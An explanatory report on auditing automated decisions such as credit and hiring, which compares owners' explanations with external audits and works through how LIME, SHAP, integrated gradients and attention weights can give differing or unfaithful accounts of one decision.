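# What Owners' Explanations and External Audits Can Establish About Automated Decisions

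## Automated decisions, the owner's explanation and the outside audit

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer model makes or largely determines. Lenders use such models to grant or refuse credit, employers to sift job applications, and public agencies to select benefit claims for investigation. A person who disputes the outcome, or an authority that doubts whether the system is lawful, can use two kinds of evidence. The organisation that controls the model can explain what the model did, and someone outside it can test the decisions. The explanation and the test can support different conclusions, partly because the people who produce them want different things.

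### The parties

The model owner is the organisation that controls the model and produces explanations of it, whether it built the model or only uses it. The decision subject is the person the model makes a decision about. An external auditor is a reviewer from outside the owner's organisation, who may be paid by the owner, appointed by a regulator or independent. The regulator is the public authority that enforces the law on such decisions, and it can demand explanations from the owner or carry out an audit itself. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) uses the scholar Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences. Here the owner is the actor and the regulator is usually the forum. The regulator can compare an audit's findings with the owner's account.

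Often one organisation builds the model and another uses it. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, treat the two as a single "creator", on the ground that a developer works for its user and their interests typically align. That seems fair about their interests, but it is less safe to assume that both know the same things about the model. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports a survey that the bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority. Third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that mattered most to the firms, according to Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. A Chinese news site's account of the survey, 凤凰网's *英国央行调查：80%金融机构已用AI智能体，仅2%赋予高自主权* (2026), says that only 24% of firms reported a deep understanding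 of these outside systems and 81% relied mainly on their suppliers' assurances. It adds that only about 100 firms completed the questionnaire and that all of them were reporting on themselves. The survey also covers AI systems that make no decisions about customers. Even so, it suggests that a firm explaining a decision will quite often be passing on what a supplier told it.

An organization that buys a score from another company is still responsible for how it uses that score. In 2015 the Finnish lender Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man who was trying to buy building materials online. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that the refusal was based on a score from an external service provider. Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the lender had discriminated and ordered it to stop, with a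 conditional fine of 100,000 euros.

### A refusal from application to notice

An invented lender, much simpler than any real one, makes the path of a decision easier to follow. It scores every applicant with one formula:

Score = 40 + 30 (if the applicant has steady income) + 20 (if the applicant lives in a favoured postcode)

The lender approves anyone who scores 75 or more. Half of all applicants live in the favoured area, and half of the applicants in each postcode area have steady income. Ms A has steady income but lives outside the favoured area. She scores 40 + 30 = 70, so the lender refuses her.

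Her application passes through several stages. The model takes in two facts about her, where a real model might use dozens or hundreds, and turns them into a score. A threshold then turns the score into a decision, and the owner can move that threshold without changing the model. Hiring systems can have more steps before the threshold. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes one that sorts applicants by job category, uses the algorithm for that category to score each applicant between 0 and 1, and applies a threshold to produce a recommendation.

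A member of staff may review the case and overrule the model before the refusal becomes final, so it matters which part of the process an audit covers. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, but Cen and Alur note that its rules leave open whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole process around it. An auditor who tests only the model will miss a reviewer who approves some borderline applicants and not others.

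The last stage is the notice to the decision subject, which may include very little of the information from earlier stages. When the man in the Finnish case asked for reasons, Svea Ekonomi first replied that its decision required no justification, then cited a statistical credit rating. Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman later examined the lender's notices in separate proceedings. According to the EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019), the ombudsman found that the notices did not explain the logic well enough for an applicant to understand the grounds of a decision.

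### One decision or many

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) defines an explanation as a description, in terms a person can follow, of how a decision-maker reached a particular conclusion from particular inputs. An explanation of why the lender refused Ms A therefore concerns one decision. An evaluation measures something about many decisions together, such as the share of applicants from each group that the lender approves. Some kinds of discrimination appear only in such aggregates, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out, but aggregate figures cannot establish whether the lender was at fault in a single case. A lender may approve all groups at similar rates and still have refused Ms A for a bad reason, or it may have refused her for a legitimate reason even though its refusals fall mostly on one group.

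The Apple Card investigation produced both an owner's explanation and an outside audit. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the card had offered him a credit limit 20 times as high as his wife's, although the couple filed joint tax returns. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated and published its findings in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). Goldman Sachs, the model owner, made the credit decisions. At the department's request, the bank explained its decision on each person who had complained to the department, naming factors such as credit score, income, indebtedness and missed payments. The department found none of these factors unlawful. Its examiners also ran a regression, a statistical method that can compare outcomes while holding other characteristics equal, on data from nearly 400,000 New York applicants. The department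 concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes.

On the question of discrimination, the regression deserves more weight than the bank's explanations because the regulator chose the method and the analysis covered far more people than those who had complained, though the data still came from the bank. But the regression could not explain any one woman's limit. Within days of the first complaints, the bank had looked again at the files of two of the wives and raised their limits to match their husbands'. Such corrections are consistent with a result about hundreds of thousands of applicants, but that result doesn't explain them.

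*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) separates explainability, whether people can understand how a system reaches its decisions, from auditability, whether the system can be independently evaluated against set standards. According to the paper, explainability helps auditors considerably, but a system can be auditable without it.

### Past decisions and tests before deployment

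Cen and Alur call an audit retrospective when it evaluates a system's past behaviour, and prospective when it takes place before deployment or tests the system on cases that have not yet arisen. Records of past decisions show what happened to real applicants and can include any changes human reviewers made. But they cover only people who applied, and the auditor reads them after the refusals have gone out. A test before deployment comes early enough to prevent harm, and the auditor can choose the cases, but invented applicants may not resemble real ones.

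New York's hiring rules require the auditor to use historical data, and allow test data only where there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result. The rules also forbid the auditor to infer anyone's race or sex. Cen and Alur point out that an employer that never recorded this information may therefore need synthetic applicants to complete the audit, even if it has a large archive of past decisions.

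Some checks run while the system is in use. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a tool with two modes. In batch mode, it reviews the hiring decisions from a given period, reports differences between groups and ranks suspicious cases for an auditor. In inline mode, it checks each decision as the system makes it and sends doubtful rejections to a person before they become final. The inline check is more useful to a candidate in Ms A's position because it can happen before she is refused.

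Whatever method an auditor uses, the result describes the model on the day of the test. Facchini had language models act as a venture investor at three points over 13 months, presenting them with start-up founders who differed only in gender, origin and university. One model showed a significantly different pattern of bias a year later under the same name.

### Cooperative and adversarial settings

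The value of an explanation depends on what its provider stands to lose by giving it. Bordt and colleagues call a setting cooperative when everyone involved shares the same goal. Examples include engineers debugging their own model and a company building a skin cancer detection tool with the doctors who will use it. A misleading explanation would hurt both the company and the doctors, so the company has good reason to look for the most informative one.

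A refused loan is the standard example of an adversarial setting. The applicant may want to show that the refusal was discriminatory, and the bank knows that whatever it discloses may be used as evidence against it. Bordt and colleagues argue that the bank's incentive is to make the decision hard to contest. People trust explanations from others whose interests differ from their own largely because they will meet again and the speaker would lose their trust by giving a false account. A loan refusal is often a single exchange, which removes that check.

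Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model's decision has no single correct explanation against which an auditor could check the bank's version. An applicant may want to know whether she was rejected for her income or her postcode, but there is no mathematically unique way to divide the responsibility between inputs, and different methods give different answers. A bank with a conflict of interest can therefore choose, without lying, whichever defensible explanation suits it. To check that an explanation relates to the model at all, an auditor must be able to submit cases and see the outputs. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an auditor who can do that should ignore the explanation and test the decisions directly.

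The argument is strong against its intended target, which is explanations that a separate method produces after the fact for a single decision. It does not cover models simple enough to read, such as the invented lender's formula, though Bordt and colleagues know of no research on how those fare in adversarial settings. They also do not claim that submitting cases will reveal every property that matters in law. Doshi-Velez and colleagues are more hopeful about explanation, but the two papers are closer than they look. To find out whether race played an improper part in a loan decision, Doshi-Velez and colleagues would change only the applicant's race and see whether the outcome changes. They count the result as an explanation. Bordt and colleagues would accept much the same experiment as a test, but only if the auditor designs and runs it, so the papers differ here mainly over who controls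 the experiment.

An explanation can also be used later in a different setting from the one it was written for. A bank's engineers may write one in good faith to improve their model, with nothing at stake, and the same document may appear two years later in a dispute with a customer. An auditor therefore has reason to ask when the owner produced an explanation and for whom.

### What an auditor can ask

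Doshi-Velez and colleagues list three things people want from an explanation: the main factors in a decision, whether changing one of them would have changed the outcome, and why two similar cases had different outcomes. An audit has to go further, with questions in five categories. The Finnish credit case shows how much the answers can differ.

- Which inputs did the model use? The man had no record of payment defaults, so the system scored him on factors such as his place of residence, gender, age and mother tongue.
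- What would have changed this decision? He would have met the lender's criteria as a woman, or as a native speaker of Swedish. An input can shift a score without carrying it across the threshold, so a list of the inputs does not answer this.
- Did groups fare differently? The system awarded men fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers.
- Were the decisions right? The lender never looked into the man's income or financial situation, and the tribunal held that nobody's ability to repay can be deduced from where they live.
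- Is the evidence genuine? The auditor needs to know that the records are complete and that the model under test is the one that made the decisions.

These are easy to confuse. Svea Ekonomi's points followed real statistics, since men in Finland default more often than women. The lender defended its method on economic grounds, according to the ombudsman's account published by Equinet, a network of European equality bodies. Such a score might predict defaults tolerably well across the population and still be unlawful, so evidence of accuracy did not answer the charge of discrimination. Accuracy is also hard to establish. A lender can see whether the people it approved paid their debts, but it never finds out whether Ms A would have paid hers.

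Whether the evidence is genuine affects all the other answers, and even regulators sometimes have to take it on trust. *Thematic review on the assessment of consumers’ creditworthiness* (2026), by Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, drew its findings from consumer lenders' own responses. It found that in 2025, about seven years after the tribunal's ruling, some lenders had not assessed whether the criteria in their scoring models were lawful under equality legislation. Some did not keep the documents behind a credit assessment until the loan ended.

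## Reading the owner's feature attributions

An owner who is asked which inputs counted in a decision will often reply with feature attributions. A feature attribution is a number given to an input to represent how much that input contributed to one output, so Ms A would receive one number for her income and another for her postcode. Each number depends on choices the owner makes before calculating it, even though it looks like a measurement of the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the main methods and concludes that none is free of assumptions.

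### Two correct explanations of one refusal

The invented lender's formula is simple enough to explain by hand. It is linear: its 30 points for steady income and 20 for a favoured postcode simply add up. For a model like this, two of the best-known methods, SHAP and integrated gradients, reduce to one rule:

Attribution = weight × (applicant's value − average value in the reference data)

The reference data are the cases against which the method compares the applicant. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) defines two properties of attribution methods. A method is linear if it treats each input separately whenever the model adds up the inputs' effects. It is complete if the attributions sum to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score in the reference data. If a method has both properties and the model is additive,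 each input's attribution is the points it contributes to the applicant's score minus the points it contributes on average in the reference data.

Each feature is coded 1 if the applicant has it and 0 if not, so Ms A has a 1 for steady income and a 0 for the favoured postcode. If the lender compares her with applicants from her own area, where half have steady income and none has the favoured postcode, her attributions are 30 × (1 − 0.5) = +15 for income and 20 × (0 − 0) = 0 for postcode. Her neighbours average 55 points and she scored 70, so income accounts for the whole difference.

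If the lender compares her with all applicants, half of whom live in the favoured area, the attribution for income stays at +15 but the one for postcode becomes 20 × (0 − 0.5) = −10. The average applicant scores 65, and the attributions again sum to the difference between her score and the average, 5 points.

Both calculations are correct. Postcode is the only thing that counted against her in the comparison with everyone, but it does not appear in the comparison with her neighbours. An owner who would rather not discuss postcodes can choose the comparison with her neighbours and reasonably say that it was comparing like with like.

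The neighbours' version also contains no negative number, although the lender refused Ms A. An attribution divides up the difference between a score and an average, and a score can be above the average but below the threshold of 75. To explain the refusal, the lender could compare Ms A with the applicants it approved. They all have steady income and the favoured postcode and score 90, so her attributions become 0 for income and −20 for postcode.

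### LIME fits a simple model nearby

Most models are too complicated for the rule above, and the methods differ in how they cope. LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, replaces the model with a simple one that imitates it near a single person. In the version that Bilodeau and colleagues tested, it works as follows:

1. Draw 100 invented cases scattered closely around the person's actual values.
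2. Run the model on each case and record the output.
3. Fit a linear formula that reproduces those outputs as closely as possible, with a penalty that keeps its weights small.
4. Report the weights as the attributions.

A LIME number is therefore a slope, an estimate of how fast the output changes with an input for people much like this one. The numbers do not divide up the score and need not add up to any particular total. On the lender's formula, a fit without the penalty would give 30 for income and 20 for postcode for every applicant, including Ms A.

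Bordt and colleagues point out that LIME's result depends on how widely it scatters its invented cases and how many it draws. If a model's score jumps at a certain income, LIME may miss the jump when it scatters the cases narrowly, and may show it as a gentle slope when it scatters them widely.

### SHAP averages over every order

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, borrows a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. The inputs take the place of the players, and the model's output is the payoff. The attribution of input i is:

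φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, where d is the total number of inputs and |S| is the number in S. To find v(S), the method keeps the applicant's values for the inputs in S, fills in the others from the reference data and averages the model's outputs. The last bracket is the marginal contribution of i, which is the change in that average from adding i to S. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before i in a random ordering of the inputs. The SHAP value of i is therefore its marginal contribution averaged over all possible orderings.

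With all applicants as the reference data, Ms A starts from the average of 65. Revealing her income raises the figure to 80, and then revealing her postcode lowers it to 70. In the other order, her postcode lowers it from 65 to 55, and her income then raises it to 70. Either way, income contributes +15 and postcode −10.

Order matters when inputs interact. Sarpong and Commey use a model that multiplies two inputs. A similar lending model might give one bonus point to applicants who have both a guarantor and a deposit. Compared with someone who has neither, a successful applicant with both gets half a point for each. Compared with someone who has a guarantor but no deposit, the same applicant gets a full point for the deposit and nothing for the guarantor.

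The number of sets of inputs doubles with each added input, so calculating exact values is generally infeasible beyond about 20 inputs. KernelSHAP works with any model and estimates the values from a sample of sets. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to calculate exact values for models built from them.

Versions of SHAP differ in how they fill in missing inputs. One may combine an applicant's large card balance with a stranger's small credit limit, so that the model scores someone who could not exist. Another uses only values consistent with the applicant's known inputs. The two versions can give different numbers when inputs are correlated, as they usually are in credit data, so "the SHAP value" is undefined unless the owner names the version.

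### Integrated gradients follows a path

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. Integrated gradients needs a model that has gradients, typically a neural network, and usually compares the applicant with a single baseline case. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the applicant, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the distance covered:

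IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here f is the model, x is the applicant, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the applicant. In practice, a computer adds up a limited number of steps; Bilodeau and colleagues used 20.

Integrated gradients uses slopes along a path, not just the slope at the input, because a model's response can level off. Sarpong and Commey give the example of 1 − e^(−5x), which rises from 0 to 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at x = 1. Someone who looked only at that slope would conclude that the input hardly mattered, but integrated gradients attributes the full 0.993 to it.

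The weak point of these attributions is the choice of baseline. If the baseline sets every input to zero, Ms A gets +30 for income and 0 for postcode, because the imaginary baseline applicant shares her unfavoured postcode. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that tables of personal data rarely offer a neutral reference point, and that the choice between zero, the mean and the median can change the attributions fundamentally. *FRInGe* (2026) describes a common remedy, which is to average over many baselines drawn from the data. This makes the result less dependent on any single baseline, but someone still has to choose the data.

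### One formula, five answers

| Method and comparison | Income | Postcode | What the numbers are |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME-style fit, no penalty | 30 | 20 | Slopes of the score near Ms A |
| SHAP, applicants from her area | +15 | 0 | Parts of her 15-point lead over the average neighbour |
| SHAP, all applicants | +15 | −10 | Parts of her 5-point lead over the average applicant |
| SHAP, approved applicants | 0 | −20 | Parts of her 20-point gap to those approved |
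| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | +30 | 0 | Parts of her 30-point lead over someone with neither advantage |

Every row is a correct description of the same formula and the same applicant.

Sarpong and Commey found published papers that treat an attribution as the effect of raising an input by one unit. Ms A's case shows why this is wrong. Her postcode attribution, measured against all applicants, is −10, but a move to the favoured area would add 20 points and get her the loan. An attribution of zero doesn't mean that the model ignores the input. Attributions also don't show whether postcode predicts repayment or whether the lender may lawfully use it.

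### Reference data in credit scoring

US lenders must give refused applicants the main reasons for the refusal, and the industry has proposed using Shapley values to select them. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair, Feng and colleagues, all then at Wells Fargo, proposed a version called Baseline Shapley, which fills in missing inputs from a chosen reference record.

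In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) test how much the choice of reference matters. They simulated credit records, trained a model made of many small decision trees, and set a cutoff that declined the riskiest 20% of applicants. They then explained 400 refusals in each of five simulations, comparing each refused applicant with 50 who had only just passed. They ran the comparison twice, first with 50 drawn at random from those who had only just passed, then with the 50 from that group whom the model treated as most similar to the refused applicant.

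Switching between the two comparison groups changed the leading reason for 32% of the refusals. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula behind the simulation changed it for only about 7%, so the choice of comparison group mattered far more than the model's errors. The records were artificial, and the share in a real loan book could be higher or lower, but a careful lender might choose either kind of group.

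One simulated applicant had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of their credit limit. Compared with the random group, missed payments contributed 1.87 to a risk gap of 1.76, on a scale where positive numbers count against the applicant, while credit use contributed −0.07, slightly in the applicant's favour. The similar applicants had all missed payments too, but on average they used only 27% of their limits. Compared with them, the contribution from missed payments fell to 0.61, and credit use became the leading reason at 1.14. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was so large, but a borrower hoping to do better next time would still draw quite different lessons from the two explanations.

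Bordt and colleagues produced the same effect in a toy dataset with two population groups. When they changed the reference set from members of one group to the entire dataset, almost all of the attribution moved from one input to the other.

*RelShap* (2026) treats the choice between the training data and the full dataset as having negligible impact, provided that the two have similar distributions, as two samples of the same population would. This does not contradict the point above, because Ms A's neighbours and the lender's applicants as a whole are different populations. The paper also cites earlier work showing that manipulated or heavily skewed reference data can badly distort SHAP.

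### Disagreement between methods and between models

The owner also chooses the attribution method. Bordt and colleagues used four methods to explain one prediction about one person in the Adult-Income dataset, which has 12 inputs, keeping the model and data the same. The methods were LIME, two versions of SHAP, and DiCE, which rates inputs by how changing them would alter the decision. One version of SHAP gave the first input a large share of the credit, while DiCE ranked the ninth input highest.

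They then kept the method and varied the model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) agreed on 94% of their predictions. For a patient on whom the two models agreed, SHAP still produced different attributions. An owner with two equally good models can therefore choose an explanation by choosing a model, and an examiner would find it hard to object to either. In a more worrying test on breast cancer data, they trained one classifier properly, to 96% accuracy, and another on random labels. Their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart.

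*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) is better evidence of how common the problem is than a few striking cases. Of the 25 data scientists interviewed, 21 had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a loan refusal for which one explanation treated a bankruptcy as a reason for the denial and another treated it as a reason against it.

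The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets. They measured how closely each pair agreed on the top inputs, their order and the direction of their effects. For a neural network trained on criminal-risk records with seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs ranked the inputs in broadly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement tended to be stronger on the German Credit dataset, which has 20 inputs. But LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on images, and some pairs of gradient methods matched consistently.

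Krishna and colleagues also asked practitioners which of two conflicting explanations they would trust. In 86% of the answers about how they settle such conflicts, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do. When they did choose, they picked KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the conflicts in which it appeared, but its popularity is not evidence that it explains the model correctly.

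Sarpong and Commey reply that much of this is not disagreement, because a slope and a share of a difference are different quantities and should not be expected to match. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, and the table of Ms A's attributions supports it. But it helps a decision subject less, because they receive a list of reasons and cannot tell which quantity the list is based on.

### Running the same method twice

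Even a single method can give different explanations of the same prediction. KernelSHAP usually works with a small random sample of the reference data, and a new sample can change the explanation. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a confident prediction of bad credit. Two runs on the same model and the same person produced top-three lists with no inputs in common.

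In their larger tests, the stability of the leading input varied. The researchers ran each explanation five times, using 100 reference cases. For one type of neural network on the German Credit data, the leading input stayed first in about 96–97% of runs. On Give Me Some Credit, a larger lending dataset, the leading input differed between two runs on the same person in 42.9% of comparisons. A better sampling method reduced that to 32%.

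Summarising the reference data into a few typical cases made the runs much more consistent, but the results often differed from those based on the full data, so consistency between runs is weak evidence that an explanation is right. Owners of tree-based models can avoid the sampling problem by using TreeSHAP, which gives exact values for any fixed set of reference data.

Retraining the model can also change how features rank. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared rankings across models of credit-card default in Taiwan. The variables with the most and the least predictive power tended to keep their ranks. The paper cautions lenders against citing a high-ranking variable as a consistent reason for refusals if its rank is unstable.

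Correlated inputs make some of this instability unavoidable. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, equally accurate models can rely on either one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, under these conditions, no ranking of inputs can be faithful to the model, stable and complete all at once.

### What attributions cannot reveal

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a positive attribution for income does not, in general, guarantee that more income would help, though people often read attributions that way. Suppose a model's only input is income, an applicant scores 70, and the reference average is 65. Completeness fixes the attribution for her income at +5, whether the score would rise, fall or stay flat as her income increased slightly from its current level.

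The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. It covers any complete and linear attribution method, including SHAP and integrated gradients, under two assumptions. First, the input must be able to vary continuously around the applicant's value, and some of the reference data must lie outside the small neighbourhood being considered. Second, the family of possible models must include functions built from straight-line pieces, as the family of ordinary neural networks does. Then, for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, the family contains a model that has both.

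An observer who sees only the attribution therefore cannot be sure of doing better than guessing. If a test uses the attribution to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart, its sensitivity (the share of one kind it detects) and specificity (the share of the other it does not flag) add up to at most 1 in the worst case, the same total a coin toss achieves.

The result shows that two common inferences don't hold in general: that a positive attribution means a higher value would raise the output, and that a zero attribution means the output doesn't respond to the input. It does not show that anyone has miscalculated, and it doesn't apply to simple models. For a linear model like the lender's, the weight can be calculated from the attribution and the reference average whenever the applicant differs from that average.

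The worst case over all possible models might not be typical of the models people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and checked whether the attribution predicted how the model's output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but nothing indicated in advance when they would.

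They suggest testing the model directly, by changing the input and looking at the output. In one example with ten inputs, about 20,000 queries would detect a relevant sensitivity more than 90% of the time without false alarms, provided the model's output cannot change too abruptly. This supports Bordt and colleagues' position that an auditor who can query the model should test it. Testing Ms A's application with only the postcode changed would take just one query.

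### Fixed protocols and readable models

A lender could remove its freedom to choose among explanations by committing to one method, one rule for choosing reference data and one sample size for every refusal. It could then no longer pick the most convenient explanation after a complaint arrives.

A fixed protocol still needs to be justified, and mathematics alone cannot fully justify it. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examined a US bank's proposed procedure for selecting reasons, which ranks possible notices by their average Baseline Shapley contribution. They found that the purpose and rules of the notice supported some of the procedure's choices but did not settle others. An auditor or regulator should therefore have a say in the protocol before anyone sees the results. Even then, the owner still chooses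 the model, and in the diabetes experiment that choice was enough to change the explanation.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different attribution methods agree more often about it. This could spare engineers some confusion. It helps less in a dispute, because the methods can agree on a wrong explanation and the owner decides how much agreement to train for.

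A more thorough answer is to use a model that people can read, such as a short decision tree, a list of rules or an additive model, in which each input contributes separately. Nair and colleagues say that a refusal is straightforward to explain when the model is additive, but not once inputs interact, even if the model is linear. An examiner who has the invented lender's formula can immediately see the 20 points for postcode and work out the attributions for any reference group.

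Bordt and colleagues, whose criticism does not cover interpretable models, worry that requiring them could hold back innovation. Krishna and colleagues note that complex models often achieve higher accuracy, and cite an experiment in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at spotting mistakes. An interpretable model's formula shows fully how it reached Ms A's result, but a lender that has to name one main reason must still choose whom to compare her with, though everyone can see that choice being made.

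### What to require with an attribution

An examiner should ask for enough material to repeat the calculation. Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist for researchers that covers much of this, and a dispute over a decision calls for some additions:

- **The output explained.** The owner should state whether the numbers explain a raw score, a probability or the final decision, and give the model version and the threshold. Ms A's +15 for income means little to someone who does not know that she scored 70 and needed 75.
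- **The reference data.** The examiner needs the actual cases and the reason for choosing them. "Comparable applicants" is not a sufficient description.
- **A second comparison.** The owner should repeat the calculation with a group that the examiner picks. For a refusal, approved applicants are a good choice, and an input that appears in only one version deserves a closer look.
- **The method and its settings.** These include the rule for filling in missing inputs and any grouping of related ones. Sudjianto and Burakov treat card balance, limit and utilisation as one group, and the attribution of a group generally differs from the sum of its members' attributions.
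- **Repeated runs, if the method uses sampling.** In one test by Hwang and colleagues, explaining 9,000 people took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds each. Five runs for one disputed refusal are cheap.
- **The history of the choices.** The owner should show when it settled on the method and reference data, and whether it has used them for all refusals or only for this one.
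- **A check against the model.** The owner should supply evidence that the attribution matches how the model behaves, preferably from a test that the examiner can repeat.

If the owner withholds the reference data, the examiner cannot check even the arithmetic and should give the attribution very little weight.

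## Reading attention weights and written reasons

An owner gets feature attributions by running a separate method on the model. Models that process text also themselves produce material that looks like a more direct explanation. Owners can show a model's attention weights as a heat map that shades the heavily weighted words in the text, and a language model can write out reasons for its own decision. Both raise the question of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what drives the model's output.

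### How attention works

Suppose the invented lender replaces its formula with a neural network that reads what applicants write about themselves. The network splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers. Attention is the step that mixes information from different tokens. For each token t, the network computes a key kₜ, which it uses for matching, and a value vₜ, which holds the content to pass on. It also computes a query q, which it matches against the keys. In the version that most language models use, the calculation runs as follows:

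1. Score each token: sₜ = q · kₜ / √m, where m is the length of the vectors. The score is high when the query and the key point in similar directions.
2. Turn the scores into weights with a function called softmax: αₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). The weights are positive and add up to 1.
3. Average the values: output = Σ αₜ vₜ.

The numbers αₜ are the attention weights. If Ms A's text contains only the tokens "permanent" and "job", with scores of 2.2 and 0, softmax gives them weights of about 0.9 and 0.1.

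Suppose, for simplicity, that each value is a single number. If both values are 4, the output is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 4 = 4. With the weights reversed, it is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 4, which is also 4. The heat map would shade "permanent" in one case and "job" in the other, but the rest of the network would receive the same number and the lender would make the same decision. The weights matter if the values are 4 and −2, because the output is then 3.4 with the original weights and −1.4 with the weights reversed.

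A token can also have a high weight and contribute nothing to the output. If "permanent" has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0, while "job" has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5, the whole output of 0.5 comes from "job", which the heat map barely shades. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists fixes that other researchers have proposed for such problems. One accounts for the size of the value vectors, and another removes the part of the weights that cannot affect the output.

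### The dispute of 2019

Researchers had often presented attention weights as showing how a model works internally. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested that assumption on tasks such as judging film reviews, diagnosing patients from hospital discharge summaries and answering questions about news articles. Their main model was a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions, so its vector for one word can contain information from all the others. They defined an explanation as a faithful account of which words were responsible for the output. They reasoned that if attention provided such an account, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction.

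The first test compared the weights with gradients, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. The weights agreed about as weakly with the change in output when each word was deleted in turn. In a simpler model that processed each word separately before the attention step, the correlation with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84.

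They then changed the weights but left the rest of the network alone. Shuffling them at random often barely changed the prediction. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the output almost the same, within 0.01 for the classification tasks. For one negative film review, the original heat map highlighted "waste" and the altered one highlighted "was", but the model's output was 0.01 with both. The clearest exception was the diabetes task. When a summary contained a few telltale words and the model predicted diabetes, moving attention away from those words changed the prediction considerably.

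Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, independently used an easier test of attention. They also wanted explanations to give the true reasons for a decision, but they tested only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of how the network had already processed the words. Their models sorted questions by topic and predicted review ratings. The researchers set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1 again, and checked whether the decision changed.

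Removing the item with the highest attention weight usually affected the output more than removing a random item. But in 84–90% of cases, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision. Serrano and Smith then removed items in ranked order, highest first, until the decision changed, and compared ranking by attention with ranking by gradients. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking changed the decision with fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

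Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the experiments with altered weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text separately, with no requirement that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers *an* explanation, so the existence of a second one does not make the first false. They proposed four tests for the binary classification tasks:

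- **Equal weights.** They trained models that had to give every word the same weight. On two news datasets, accuracy hardly changed, so attention could not explain much there. On the diabetes task, the F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- **Different starting points.** They trained eight models that differed only in their random initial settings. In some diabetes cases the attention weights varied a good deal anyway, which made the altered weights look less remarkable.
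- **Reuse in a simpler model.** They gave the trained weights to a model that could not see neighbouring words. On the diabetes task it scored 0.753, against 0.404 with equal weights, so the weights did contain information about which words mattered.
- **A trained adversary.** They trained a complete second model to copy the first one's predictions while using different attention weights. It succeeded, though its weights were less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had found. On three of the four datasets, the adversary's weights were much less useful to the simpler model than the originals.

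Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute much of the disagreement to different meanings of "explanation". A plausible explanation gives a person a sensible account of the decision, and attention can provide one even if other accounts would also fit. A faithful explanation has to describe what the model did, and they advise caution to anyone who expects attention to provide the only true account.

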